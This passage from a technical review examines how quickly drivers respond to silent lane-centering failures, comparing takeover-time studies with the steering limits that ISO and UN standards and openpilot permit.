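The 2.72-second average comes mostly from Level 3 and above. Only 62 of the 520 group averages came from Level 2, and their mean was 2.14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also excluded studies that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, although many Level 2 cars require this.

The Level 2 mean is still longer than the 1.1 to 1.5 seconds that surprised drivers needed to brake in the road tests of manual driving, which suggests that supervising slows drivers down. The gap is only a rough guide, because the tests differed in their hazards, equipment and required responses. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares the two directly in a simulator experiment, which avoids some of these differences. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off Level 2 automation than when they were driving themselves.

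The overall averages are misleading for silent failures. Zhang and colleagues report a mean response time of 2.40 seconds without a takeover request and 2.75 seconds with one, but requests were much more common at the higher levels of automation, where drivers were often busy with something else. Within studies that tested both conditions, a request shortened the response by 0.58 seconds on average. BMW also found that requests shortened responses on the highway.

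Later reviews also found that alerts shorten takeover time, though by varying amounts. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 83 takeover studies and found that silent failures and handheld tasks were among the strongest causes of delay. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, found that an alert cut takeover time by 64.7%. The reduction in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was much smaller, at half a second, or about a fifth of their overall average.

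#### Steering compared with braking

An average that combines braking, steering and pressing a button also hides differences between them. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 people take over from a simulated Level 3 system in different runs by using the pedals, turning the steering wheel or pressing a dedicated button. Each takeover request came five seconds before the driver had to act.

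Drivers generally took over faster with the pedals than with the steering wheel. Karimi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which drivers who braked reacted sooner than those who steered, and suggest that steering takes more thought. This weakens the analogy between steering and braking in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. But the participants in this simulator had to join or leave a motorway or avoid two crashed cars. Steering back into a lane is a simpler decision and may not take as long.

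Drivers can take far longer to regain normal control of the car than to make their first input. McDonald and colleagues cite evidence that regaining control may take up to 40 seconds, though much of that time may involve small corrections that pose no danger.

### The 1.87-second minimum from track tests

Li and colleagues state that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over control of speed. The steering figure is shorter than the 2.5-second allowance, but they calculated it by adding two times from different tests rather than measuring it directly.

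The larger part, 1.40 seconds, comes from tests in which cars drove towards obstacles such as an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. In nine cases, the car did not recognize the obstacle and the test driver took over, on average 1.40 seconds before the car would have hit it. This is the time remaining before the collision, not the driver's reaction time. The test instructions largely determined it, because drivers were to take over once the time to collision had fallen to two seconds or less.

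To this, Li and colleagues add 0.47 seconds, the time between one car's lane-departure warning and its departure from the lane in a bend:

1.40 + 0.47 = 1.87 seconds

They obtain the figure for speed control by adding Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time to the same 1.40 seconds:

1.40 + 2.72 = 4.12 seconds

Neither sum measures how long a driver takes to steer back into the lane. In the tighter bend, both cars left the lane at 120 km/h, and the test drivers let them continue without taking over because the closed track made it safe. Li and colleagues also treat 2.72 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs, although it is an average and many groups of drivers were slower.

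The tests involved two young, experienced drivers who knew the procedure in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their times relatively short reference values. In four obstacle tests, the drivers took over 0.48 to 1.83 seconds after a warning. These are actual response times, but four results from briefed drivers facing obstacles are weak evidence of how long an ordinary driver would take to notice a steering failure that comes without a warning.

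The tests are more informative about how late the cars' warnings came. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The second car was 36 centimetres from the line when it issued its warning, nearly twice as far as the first, but it had less time left because it was moving sideways faster.

BMW's fastest driver, at 0.417 seconds, could have started steering before either car left the lane, but with only about a tenth of a second to stop the drift. The slowest, at 1.435 seconds, would have started about 0.9 seconds too late. BMW timed its drivers from the car's movement, so this comparison assumes that they would respond about as quickly to a departure warning. A driver who waits for such a late warning will usually leave the lane.

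### Why the spread matters more than the average

The results vary so much partly because the researchers tested drivers in very different states and used different clocks.

| Source | Drivers and situation | What the time covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues | 18 attentive drivers, abrupt drifts on a highway | First sideways movement to first steering | 0.417–1.435 s |
| Li and colleagues | Two briefed drivers, obstacles on a test track | Warning to takeover | 0.48–1.83 s |
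| Zhang and colleagues | Level 2, 62 group averages, mostly from simulators | Request or event to first intervention | 2.14 s on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Drivers holding a device, 108 group averages | Request or event to first intervention | 3.61 s on average |

The 2.5-second allowance is long for a driver who is watching the road when the car drifts abruptly. The slowest of BMW's drivers needed about a second less. But it is short for someone holding a phone, because drivers in such conditions take more than a second longer than the allowance on average. Ten or so drivers on the Swedish track never started to steer, so a longer fixed allowance would not have described their behaviour any better.

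An average can hide this difference. If nine drivers out of ten respond after one second and the tenth takes ten seconds, the average is 1.9 seconds, well below the 2.5-second allowance, even though one driver in ten takes four times the allowance. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average and the standard deviation of takeover times, so drivers tend to differ more from one another in situations where they are slower on average.

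A safety engineer has to plan for the slowest driver in ten, but *Dirty Road Can Attack* assumes a fully attentive driver, who is more like the other nine. If such a driver responds to an attack as quickly as BMW's participants responded to abrupt drifts, the 2.5-second limit overestimates the time available for the attack by at least a second.

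## How fast a failing lane-centering system can move the car

A driver who responds in 1.4 seconds may be too late, depending on how far the car has moved by then. Simple mechanics is enough to work this out for any lane width and steering strength. Designers limit how hard a lane-centering system can steer, but the usual limits still let a car reach the lane line in well under 2.5 seconds.

### The room on either side of the car

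A car in the middle of its lane has the same room on both sides:

room = (lane width − car width) / 2

*Dirty Road Can Attack* applies this to a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors. In a highway lane 3.6 metres wide, the car has 0.735 metres of room on each side. A local-road lane 2.7 metres wide is three quarters as wide but leaves only 0.285 metres on each side, less than 40% of the room in the highway lane.

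These distances depend on which part of the car is measured. If the mirrors stick out 15 centimetres beyond the tyres, the tyres have 0.435 metres left on the local road, about 50% more than the mirrors have. The formula also assumes that the car starts in the centre of the lane. A car already 20 centimetres off centre has 0.535 metres left on the highway and less than 0.09 metres on the local road.

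### Why one bad camera frame does almost nothing

The version of openpilot in *Dirty Road Can Attack* detects the lane 20 times a second, so each camera frame controls the steering for 50 milliseconds. In that time, the software sends five steering commands, each of which can change the steering angle by no more than 0.25 degrees. Even if a wrongly detected lane calls for 90 degrees of steering, the steering turns by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, the car moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres in those 50 milliseconds.

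A rough calculation supports this figure. In a car of this size, turning the steering wheel 1.25 degrees turns the front wheels about 0.07 degrees. At 45 mph, that accelerates the car sideways at about 0.2 metres per second squared, moving it a quarter of a millimetre in 50 milliseconds. If the next frame is correct, the steering can return as quickly as it turned. The car would then drift at about one centimetre per second and take almost half a minute to reach the lane line on the local road, even if nothing corrected the drift.

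A failure is therefore dangerous only if it persists. While the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the car's sideways acceleration grows steadily, and the distance it moves sideways grows with the cube of the time. The same rough calculation gives the following distances at 45 mph.

| Consecutive bad frames | Time | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | less than 0.3 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1 cm |
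| 10 | 0.50 s | 8 cm |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 28 cm |

About fifteen bad frames in a row are enough to bring the car to the line on the local road. A real car would take somewhat longer, because the calculation leaves out steering delay and tyre slip, but most of the movement would still come at the end. The car covers only an eighth of the distance in the first half of the time any such drift takes.

The sideways acceleration from a given steering angle rises roughly with the square of the speed, so the same 1.25 degrees has about twice the effect at 65 mph as at 45 mph. A fixed limit on the steering angle that is strict enough for a motorway would leave a car unable to turn a corner in town. Standards for lane-keeping systems avoid this problem by limiting the sideways acceleration instead.

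### Drifting at a steady speed

After a disturbance, the front wheels may be straight again while the car still points slightly out of its lane. It then drifts at a constant sideways speed:

sideways speed = v sin θ

where v is the car's forward speed and θ is the angle between its heading and the lane. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), an error of one degree gives a sideways speed of 0.52 metres per second. The car uses up the 0.735 metres of room on the highway in about 1.4 seconds. With an error of a quarter of a degree, it takes about 5.6 seconds.

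The times are shorter on the local road, even though the car is slower. At 20 metres per second, a one-degree error moves the car across the available 0.285 metres in 0.8 seconds, and a quarter-degree error does so in 3.3 seconds.

The car would reach the line in exactly 2.5 seconds if the error were 0.56 degrees on the highway or 0.33 degrees on the local road. A difference of a fraction of a degree therefore determines whether a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond starts steering before or after the car reaches the line.

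### Drifting faster and faster

If the system instead holds the wheels at a slight angle, the car follows a curve out of the lane and its sideways speed keeps rising. With a steady sideways acceleration a, the distance y after a time t is

y = at²/2

Setting t to 2.5 seconds and y to the room in the lane gives the break-even acceleration:

- highway: a = 2 × 0.735 / 2.5² ≈ 0.24 m/s²
- local road: a = 2 × 0.285 / 2.5² ≈ 0.09 m/s²

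Any sideways acceleration above these values takes the car to the line in less than 2.5 seconds. The two values are only about 2.4% and 0.9% of the acceleration due to gravity. At the highway value, the car has moved just 18 centimetres after 1.25 seconds, but at 2.5 seconds it reaches the line moving sideways at 0.59 metres per second, so a driver who first steers then is too late to keep it in the lane.

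The formula also applies to the opposite fault, in which the system steers too little and the car goes straight where the road bends. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates outward at v²/R, where R is the radius of the bend. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 3.8 kilometres is tight enough for the car to reach the line in 2.5 seconds.

ISO 11270 (2014), the international standard for lane keeping assistance, counts a road as straight if its radius is more than five kilometres. On a road that only just qualifies, a car that stopped steering at 30 metres per second would reach the lane line in 2.9 seconds. On a bend with a radius of about 1.1 kilometres, it would take 1.4 seconds.

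### How much steering the standards permit

Under comma.ai's safety requirements, openpilot must not change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react. According to a footnote to the company's *Safety* page, the actuator limits follow ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, a standard for adaptive cruise control, and at the maximum steering they allow, openpilot takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways.

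ISO 11270 sets the sideways limits. A lane-keeping action may accelerate the car sideways at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, should average no more than 5 metres per second cubed over any half-second.

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, sets the same two limits for driver-activated systems that keep cars and light vans in their lane. The text on Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (2018) sets a slightly lower acceleration limit, 2.5 metres per second squared, for buses and heavier goods vehicles.

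The limits in openpilot come from ISO 11270, which covers systems that step in to help a person who is driving, whereas openpilot steers all the time. A draft revision at ISO explicitly separates those systems from ones that reduce the work of steering through "sustained lateral control". The difference doesn't affect the numbers, because UN Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 systems and sets the same two limits for cars (2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

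### Checking the 0.9 seconds

The footnote omits the calculation behind the 0.9 seconds, but the two limits are enough to attempt it. The result depends on how one interprets the limit on jerk.

If the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared from the first instant, it would cover one metre in √(2 × 1/3) ≈ 0.82 seconds. This slightly underestimates the time because it ignores the jerk limit. If the jerk could never exceed 5 metres per second cubed, the acceleration would take 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum and the car would need 1.10 seconds to cover the metre, which overestimates the time.

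The standard, however, limits only the average jerk over half a second. An average of 5 metres per second cubed lets the acceleration rise by 2.5 metres per second squared in that time, and the wording allows the whole rise to come at the start. In the worst case, the car therefore accelerates sideways at 2.5 metres per second squared for the first half-second and at 3 after that. It moves 31 centimetres in the first half-second and reaches one metre after 0.88 seconds, which rounds to comma.ai's figure.

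The company probably arrived at it this way, or in a similar way. But the car has to move less than one metre to reach the line. The table also gives the times for the two lanes.

| Reading of the limits | 1 m | Highway line (0.735 m) | Local-road line (0.285 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration at once | 0.82 s | 0.70 s | 0.44 s |
| Jerk averaged over half a second | 0.88 s | 0.76 s | 0.48 s |
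| Jerk never above 5 m/s³ | 1.10 s | 0.98 s | 0.70 s |

On any of these readings, a system that steers the wrong way as hard as it is allowed to would move the car to the lane line on the highway in less than a second. Even the fastest driver in BMW's highway experiment, who steered after about 0.4 seconds, would have had little time left on the local road. The slowest, who took about 1.4 seconds, would have been too late on both roads. If the driver took the full 2.5 seconds to steer, the car would move almost nine metres sideways, more than the width of two highway lanes.

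These times are still useful as a lower bound, provided that something enforces the limits when the rest of the system is wrong. In openpilot, the panda, a separate device between the computer and the car, enforces them. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes the panda's code as an extra layer on top of the limits that carmakers build into their steering systems. A completely wrong lane detection can then produce a request for any steering angle, but it cannot make the car leave the lane faster than the enforced limits allow.

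### Why designers do not simply cap the steering

Capping the sideways acceleration at the break-even value of 0.24 metres per second squared would give every driver 2.5 seconds before the car reached the line. It would also limit the car's ability to follow real bends, because the steering motor responds in the same way to a real bend and a falsely detected one. The next table shows how each cap would limit the car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The times assume that the full acceleration starts at once.

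| Cap on sideways acceleration | Time to the highway line | Tightest bend the car can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 m/s² | 2.5 s | 3,800 m radius |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 s | 1,800 m radius |
| 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1,100 m radius |
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 300 m radius |

With the lowest cap, the system would be useful only on almost straight roads. On tighter bends the car would run wide, so the cap would replace one of the two hazards that Becker and colleagues describe, too much steering, with the other, too little steering.

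A system limited to 0.24 metres per second squared would also be illegal under UN Regulation 79. The regulation sets both a minimum and a maximum for the acceleration up to which a system must be able to hold its lane. According to the text in the Federal Register of Legislation, the minimum for cars is 0.5 metres per second squared between 60 and 100 km/h, 0.8 between 100 and 130 km/h, and 0.3 above that. Even the weakest system allowed at 108 km/h could move the car to the line in 1.4 seconds.

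Carmakers have an interest in a higher limit on lateral acceleration, since drivers find a system that stops steering on bends of little use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to document GRVA/2020/7* (2020) records an attempt to raise the maximum to 4 metres per second squared at up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 at 80 km/h, provided there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C. At 60 km/h, the change would have let a car follow a bend with a radius of about 70 metres instead of 93. The later regulation for Level 2 systems kept the limit at 3.

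#### Slowing down, or steering more gradually

A car with a low cap on lateral acceleration could follow tighter bends by slowing down, and UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to be able to adapt the car's speed to the curvature of the road. But to stay within the 0.24 m/s² cap on a bend with a radius of 1.1 kilometres, a car travelling at 108 km/h would have to slow to about 59 km/h, which would itself be a hazard on a motorway.

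Another option is to let the system steer as hard as it needs to but limit how quickly the steering builds up. *Torque Limits*, a documentation page for the hobbyist steering device Torque Interceptor 2, describes such a design. The device's maximum torque is high enough for most roads, but a separate limit on how fast the torque can change is meant to stop a car on a straight road from leaving a 3.7-metre lane in less than 1.7 seconds. That is about twice the minimum time under the standards' limits, but 0.8 seconds less than the 2.5-second driver reaction allowance.

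Limiting lateral jerk enough to reach 2.5 seconds would make the car very slow to turn. On the highway, the limit would be 0.28 metres per second cubed, about one eighteenth of the permitted average. The car would need 2.8 seconds to build up the lateral acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared required for a bend with a 1.1-kilometre radius. If the bend began abruptly, the car would run about two metres wide in that time. Real bends usually tighten gradually, which would reduce the error, and a system that detected the bend in advance could start to steer early. The limit would also make the system less able to correct for a gust of wind.

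#### Limits that change with the road

A more promising approach is to allow strong steering only where the road requires it. One of Becker and colleagues' example requirements is to limit the system's torque to what the current situation needs. UN Regulation 171 similarly lists limiting the steering output and determining the type of road among the ways to keep a system controllable. A system could then use a cap close to 0.24 metres per second squared on a straight motorway and raise it before each bend.

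To set the limit, the system has to know where the bends are. If it relies on its lane detector, a falsely detected bend will both cause the steering and raise the limit meant to prevent it. The limit would need a separate source, such as a map, but maps can be out of date, and the system can place the car on the wrong road. Becker and colleagues also want the system to enter a safe state and notify the driver when the calculated torque exceeds the limit. This would catch absurd commands but miss plausible ones, such as a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, which takes the car to the line in 1.4 seconds.

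No cap helps when the system steers too little. If it fails in the middle of a bend, the time the car takes to reach the lane line depends only on the car's speed, the bend's radius and the room in the lane.

### The driver who can override at once

Designers would reply that their limits are meant to keep the car controllable for an attentive driver who can overrule the system at any moment, not to allow 2.5 seconds for a reaction. The *Safety* page calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for using openpilot safely, and the actuator limits are part of what else is needed. Pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button must return control immediately. ISO likewise requires that the driver be able to override a lane-keeping action at any time, including by turning the wheel, and UN Regulation 79 caps the force needed to do so at 50 newtons.

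There is a reasonable case for the permitted limits on lane-centering steering. The system would be useless on bends if it could steer only gently, but without any limit it might swerve before the driver could react. The permitted limits lie between these extremes, and a driver holding the wheel and watching the road has some chance of catching even a severe fault.

The system stops steering immediately when the driver presses the brake, but the driver must first notice that something is wrong and decide to act. Meanwhile, the car keeps moving sideways. Switching off the system's steering does not straighten the car. At the end of comma.ai's 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation, the car is drifting sideways at about 2.4 metres per second, and the driver still has to steer it back.

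The force limit leaves a similar gap. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, 50 newtons at the rim produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, which most adults can manage if they are ready for it. But drivers whom Garbacik and colleagues tested with a hand on the wheel could cope with sudden torques of only up to 1.7 newton-metres. The first figure measures the effort of overriding a system and the second the size of an unexpected torque, but strength evidently isn't what limits a driver in the first second of a fault.

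Doing nothing is less safe on a bend than on a straight road. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* reminds developers that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option", which is nearly true on a straight road because a centred car that stops steering stays in its lane for a while. On a bend with a radius of 1.1 kilometres, a car that goes straight ahead at 108 km/h leaves its lane in 1.4 seconds, as quickly as if it had accelerated sideways out of a straight lane at 0.8 metres per second squared. Doing nothing is safe there only if the driver is already steering or starts to within a fraction of that time.

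UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a system's control actions to remain controllable even when they result from a failure, taking into account "the driver's potential reaction time, as relevant to the situation". Becker and colleagues propose that manufacturers check that the driver has enough time to resume steering if the function is lost without an alert, in every situation where lane centering is allowed to operate. Neither text gives a reaction time in seconds, so the manufacturer has to choose one. If it chooses more than about a second, a car on a highway may reach the lane line before that time is up, at the steering limits in force.

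## How drivers notice a drift that builds gradually

Drivers take longer to respond when the car drifts more slowly, so it is hard to choose one reaction time for every steering fault. Someone who responds to an abrupt swerve within a second may let a gentle drift continue for five seconds. That driver may be just as attentive in both cases, because a slow drift is harder to recognize and leaves more time to act.

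### When to start the clock

When a failure is gradual, there is no obvious moment from which to measure the driver's reaction time. The lane-centering system sends its first wrong steering command, the car then begins to move sideways, and only later has it moved far enough for a person to notice. These events can be seconds apart in a slow drift, but in an abrupt failure they are so close together that the choice of starting point hardly matters.

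Suppose, for illustration, that a driver notices a drift once the car has moved 10 centimetres sideways and starts to steer one second later. If the car accelerates sideways at 0.8 metres per second squared, it covers the 10 centimetres in 0.5 seconds, so the driver's response time, measured from the first sideways movement, is 1.5 seconds. At 0.04 metres per second squared, the car takes 2.2 seconds to move as far, and the response time is 3.2 seconds. The second response time is more than twice as long, even though the driver starts to steer one second after noticing the drift in both cases.

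No fixed distance would work as a general definition of a noticeable drift. Cars wander a little even when lane centering works properly, and a driver used to that has no reason to react. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar problem in conflicts between road users, where real traffic often provides no clear event from which to time a response. It adopts a proposal by Engström and colleagues (2022) to start timing at the first surprising evidence, meaning the first sign that contradicts what the driver expects. By that definition, timing would start at an offset of 20 centimetres for a driver whose car normally keeps to the middle of the lane, but not for one whose car often strays that far.

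The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because researchers cannot see what a driver expects. They can instead start timing when the fault begins and measure how the response changes when faults are more gradual.

### Steering faults of different severity

Mole and colleagues tested 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32. They sat in a fixed-base simulator, so they could see the car's movement but not feel it. The simulated car drove at 8 metres per second (18 mph) on a road three metres wide, which ran straight for two seconds and then entered a bend with a radius of 80 metres. The car followed a recording of a well-practised driver, and the participants kept their hands loosely on the steering wheel as it turned with the car.

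Five to nine seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant bias to the steering without an alert. They phased it in over half a second so that a sudden jolt would not reveal it. Participants had to keep the car within the road edges, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

The researchers described the severity of each fault by F, the time to lane crossing at the moment of failure, so a smaller F means a more severe fault. They repeated four severities many times, from F = 2.23 seconds, at which the car stopped turning and ran straight, to F = 9.55 seconds. To make the faults less predictable, they mixed in 24 others, the gentlest of which would have taken 19.5 seconds to carry the car off the road. Each participant completed 192 trials, half of them while doing a memory task.

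If drivers always needed the same time to respond, every extra second of F would leave them one more second at takeover. If they always waited until the car was a certain time from the edge, a longer F would leave them no more time at all. The results lie between these extremes. Without the memory task, the mean time left at takeover, in seconds, was

time left = 0.33 + 0.36F

The mean response time is the rest of F:

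response time = F − (0.33 + 0.36F) = 0.64F − 0.33

The formula gives a response after about 0.95 seconds when F = 2 seconds, just below the tested range, which leaves 1.05 seconds. When F = 4.7 seconds, drivers respond after about 2.7 seconds and have 2.0 seconds left. The next table applies the formula to the four repeated severities.

| Time to lane crossing at failure (F) | Mean response time | Mean time left at takeover |
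|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.10 s | 1.13 s |
| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 2.01 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.23 s | 2.89 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.78 s | 3.77 s |

Drivers took more than five times as long to respond to the gentlest of these faults as to the most severe, but had over three times as much time to spare. For each extra second available, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to act and kept the other 0.36 seconds as margin.

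A mean response of 2.5 seconds corresponds to F ≈ 4.4 seconds, so the usual reaction allowance matches the mean response in this experiment at only one severity of fault. For the most severe fault, an analyst assuming 2.5 seconds would conclude that the car leaves the road before the driver acts, but the average participant took over with more than a second left. For the gentlest repeated fault, the same assumption would put the driver's response more than three seconds too early. This error is harmless if the road edge is the only hazard, but not if a lorry is close to the line.

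Drivers also steered harder when they had less time. Extrapolation from the fitted relationship suggests that the first correction peaked at a steering-wheel angle of about 20 degrees when drivers had two seconds remaining, and about 36 degrees when they had one. The peak came 0.64 seconds after takeover on average. A severe fault therefore produces a quick response, but also a sharper correction with less room for error.

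### The same driver on different trials

Individual responses varied widely around these averages. In the model of Mole and colleagues, the standard deviation of the time left is about 30% of its mean for a new driver. With F = 4.7 seconds, that is 0.6 seconds. About two thirds of responses would come between 2.1 and 3.3 seconds after the fault, and about one in twenty would fall outside 1.5 to 3.9 seconds.

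About 61% of this spread came from variation between trials by the same driver, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. The rest reflected uncertainty in the model's estimates. Selecting drivers with fast reactions would therefore remove only the smaller part of the variation. However, the participants were mostly young and from one university, and drivers in general probably differ from one another more than these participants did.

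The spread also grew as the faults became gentler. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) studied silent failures in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are tasks unrelated to driving, such as using a screen). According to Mole and colleagues, drivers in that study similarly responded more slowly and more variably on straight roads than on bends, where a failure is more urgent.

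#### A second task for the mind

The memory task occupied participants' attention without taking their eyes off the road. They listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button with a thumb whenever they heard one of two target letters, and reported at the end how often each came up. Their fingers stayed free to pull the paddle.

With the task, drivers took over about 0.1 seconds later (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19), so the effect was probably real but small. The spread of responses grew by about 10%, although the data are also compatible with no increase. With the same time left, drivers also steered about 12% less at the peak of the first correction than they did without the task. The extra load made them respond later and more gently, which is a poor combination when the car is close to the edge.

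Results from other studies differ on how much mental load matters. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, purely auditory tasks made little difference to takeover time. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues note in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* that some studies find no effect on the timing or quality of takeovers, while others find slower responses and a higher risk of crashing. Mole and colleagues were better able to detect a small effect because each participant dealt with almost a hundred faults per condition. In their experiment, fault severity mattered far more than the memory task.

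### How often the car would leave the road

In the trials without the memory task, every driver who took over did so before the car reached the road edge. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road only nine times, always after the driver had taken control. Mole and colleagues then used their fitted model to estimate how often simulated drivers would take over too late.

The researchers counted a takeover as unsafe if the driver had less than half a second left before the car reached the edge, because a car that close may leave the road even after the driver starts to steer. The limit is approximate. One driver took over with 0.46 seconds left and stayed on the road, while another took over with 0.9 seconds left and still went off it.

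| Fault | Unsafe without memory task | Unsafe with memory task |
|---|---|---|
| F = 2 s | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| F above 4 s | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

These figures are averages over many simulated drivers, and some drivers did considerably worse. For the two-second fault with the memory task, the upper end of the predicted range was about 10%.

The risk in the bottom row does not keep falling as faults become gentler, even though a driver with ten seconds should hardly ever be too late. Mole and colleagues attribute this to their model, in which the spread of responses keeps growing with F. They think the spread probably levels off, but they could not estimate where because each trial ended after 15 seconds, which cut off the slowest responses.

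Mole and colleagues' estimates are very sensitive to further delay. They considered two cases in which a car stops turning in a bend and goes straight on. F is 1.6 seconds at 60 mph on a rural road with a radius of 500 metres, and 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on a motorway with a radius of two kilometres. If drivers needed one more second than in the experiment, more than three quarters of these failures would end with the car leaving its lane. They chose one second to match the effect of practice in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

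The true margin would be smaller still, because the model treats the car as a point. In the motorway case, the formula gives a mean response after 1.4 seconds, which is 1.3 seconds before that point reaches the lane line. But the side of a car 1.8 metres wide reaches the line after 1.9 seconds, which leaves half a second. The simulated car had no body, so it is unknown whether drivers would respond sooner if they could see the side of their own car approaching the line.

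### Reasons to treat these times as a best case

Every trial contained a fault, and the participants knew their task was to catch it. In the repeated trials, the fault always began six seconds after the start. There was no traffic and almost nothing else to look at. A driver on the road may supervise the system for months without a serious fault, and may be looking at a mirror or a phone when one occurs. Mole and colleagues therefore describe their estimates of unsafe outcomes as a lower bound.

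Some features of the experiment may have slowed drivers' reactions. The simulator did not move and produced no road noise, so participants could not feel or hear the car change course. Pulling a paddle is also an unusual way to take over, although it probably adds little time when the hands are already on the wheel. These effects would have to be large to outweigh the advantage of expecting a fault every 15 seconds.

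The formula is not reliable below F = 2.23 seconds, the most severe fault tested. At F = 0.5 seconds, it predicts that the driver responds slightly before the fault occurs. Real response times must level off at some minimum, but the experiment does not show where. The rural-road case, at 1.6 seconds, is outside the tested range, so its predicted risk is less reliable than the motorway's. All the data also come from one speed, 18 mph, and one bend radius. Drivers at 70 mph would plausibly also act later when they have more time, but the numbers 0.33 and 0.36 may well be different.

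### Reacting to a running total

One possible explanation for the slower responses is that drivers wait until the error reaches a certain size, which takes longer if it grows slowly. Another is that the brain accumulates evidence by keeping something like a running total of the error over time, and the driver acts once the total is high enough. A small, lasting error can then have the same effect as a large, brief one.

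The two accounts make different predictions. Let the error grow at a steady rate r, so that it equals rt after a time t. A driver with a fixed threshold E acts when

rt = E, at time t = E/r

A driver who accumulates the error acts when the total reaches some amount A:

rt²/2 = A, at time t = √(2A/r)

If the error grows a quarter as fast, the first driver takes four times as long to act and does so at the same error as before. The second driver takes only twice as long and acts at half the previous error.

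The results of Mole and colleagues fit drivers accumulating error better than drivers waiting for a fixed error, if the error is the car's heading. The steering bias in the gentlest repeated fault was about one nineteenth of the bias in the most severe. A driver who waited for a fixed heading error would have taken 19 times as long to respond to the gentlest fault as to the most severe, while one who accumulated heading error would have taken about 4.4 times as long. The fitted formula gives 5.3 times.

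But the comparison is also consistent with a simpler rule, that drivers respond once the car has drifted a certain distance sideways. That distance is the running total of the car's heading error multiplied by its speed, so a driver following this rule would also have taken 4.4 times as long. Telling the two rules apart requires an experiment that varies the car's position separately from its heading.

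#### Tests on steering

Goodridge, Mole and colleagues (2022), in *Steering is initiated based on error accumulation*, ran a simulator experiment with 20 drivers. A line appeared on the ground at one or two degrees to the car's path, and the drivers had to steer back onto it. In some trials the car started on the line, and in others it had already travelled four or eight metres along its path away from the line. In further trials the car ran parallel to the line, so that drivers could not simply steer every time.

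Drivers were farther from the line when they began to steer if the angle was larger or the car had started farther away, so they were not waiting for a fixed distance. A four-metre head start shortened their reaction time by 40 milliseconds on average, but another four metres shortened it by only 10 milliseconds more. Accumulation predicts this smaller second reduction, whereas a fixed threshold predicts two equal reductions.

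These differences are tiny compared with a 2.5-second allowance. Four metres of travel put the car about 10 centimetres farther from the line on average, and drivers were also about 10 centimetres farther from it when they responded. They reacted after nearly the same time wherever they started, perhaps because the instructions told them to steer as fast and as smoothly as possible. The results are evidence against a fixed threshold, but they are little guide to how long drivers will tolerate a slow drift when nobody has asked them to respond quickly. Goodridge and colleagues also suggest that drivers might use something closer to a fixed threshold in a narrow lane, where straying too far has serious consequences.

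The simulated view in this experiment pointed slightly away from the direction of travel, which might have encouraged drivers to accumulate evidence. Goodridge, Billington and colleagues removed this mismatch in *Error Accumulation When Steering Toward Curves* and used curved lines instead of straight ones. Their 11 drivers again responded at larger errors when the error grew faster.

The test closest to partial automation is an experiment with 50 drivers, which Goodridge and colleagues describe in an abstract for the *AVA Virtual Spring Meeting 29th March 2021* (2021), a vision conference. The automation failed silently at different severities, and drivers had to switch it off and steer to stay in the lane. When the error grew faster, drivers responded sooner, but the error was larger by then and they steered more, as the accumulation account predicts. The abstract does not give response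 times in seconds, so it supports that account but does not provide a better figure for the allowance.

Steering models had already used the same idea for ordinary driving. Markkula and colleagues' *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2018) treats lane keeping as a series of separate corrections, each of which starts when enough error has accumulated. The model allows 0.05 seconds for perception and 0.1 seconds for movement. If those values are about right, a driver who takes several seconds to respond to a slow drift spends nearly all of that time accumulating evidence, and moving the hands faster would barely shorten the response.

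### What the driver expects the automation to do

Researchers have studied evidence accumulation in more detail for braking, where the main evidence is looming, the growth of the image of the car ahead on the driver's retina. Dividing the image's angular width by its growth rate gives an estimate of the time to collision. If the image is two degrees wide and growing by half a degree per second, a collision is about four seconds away.

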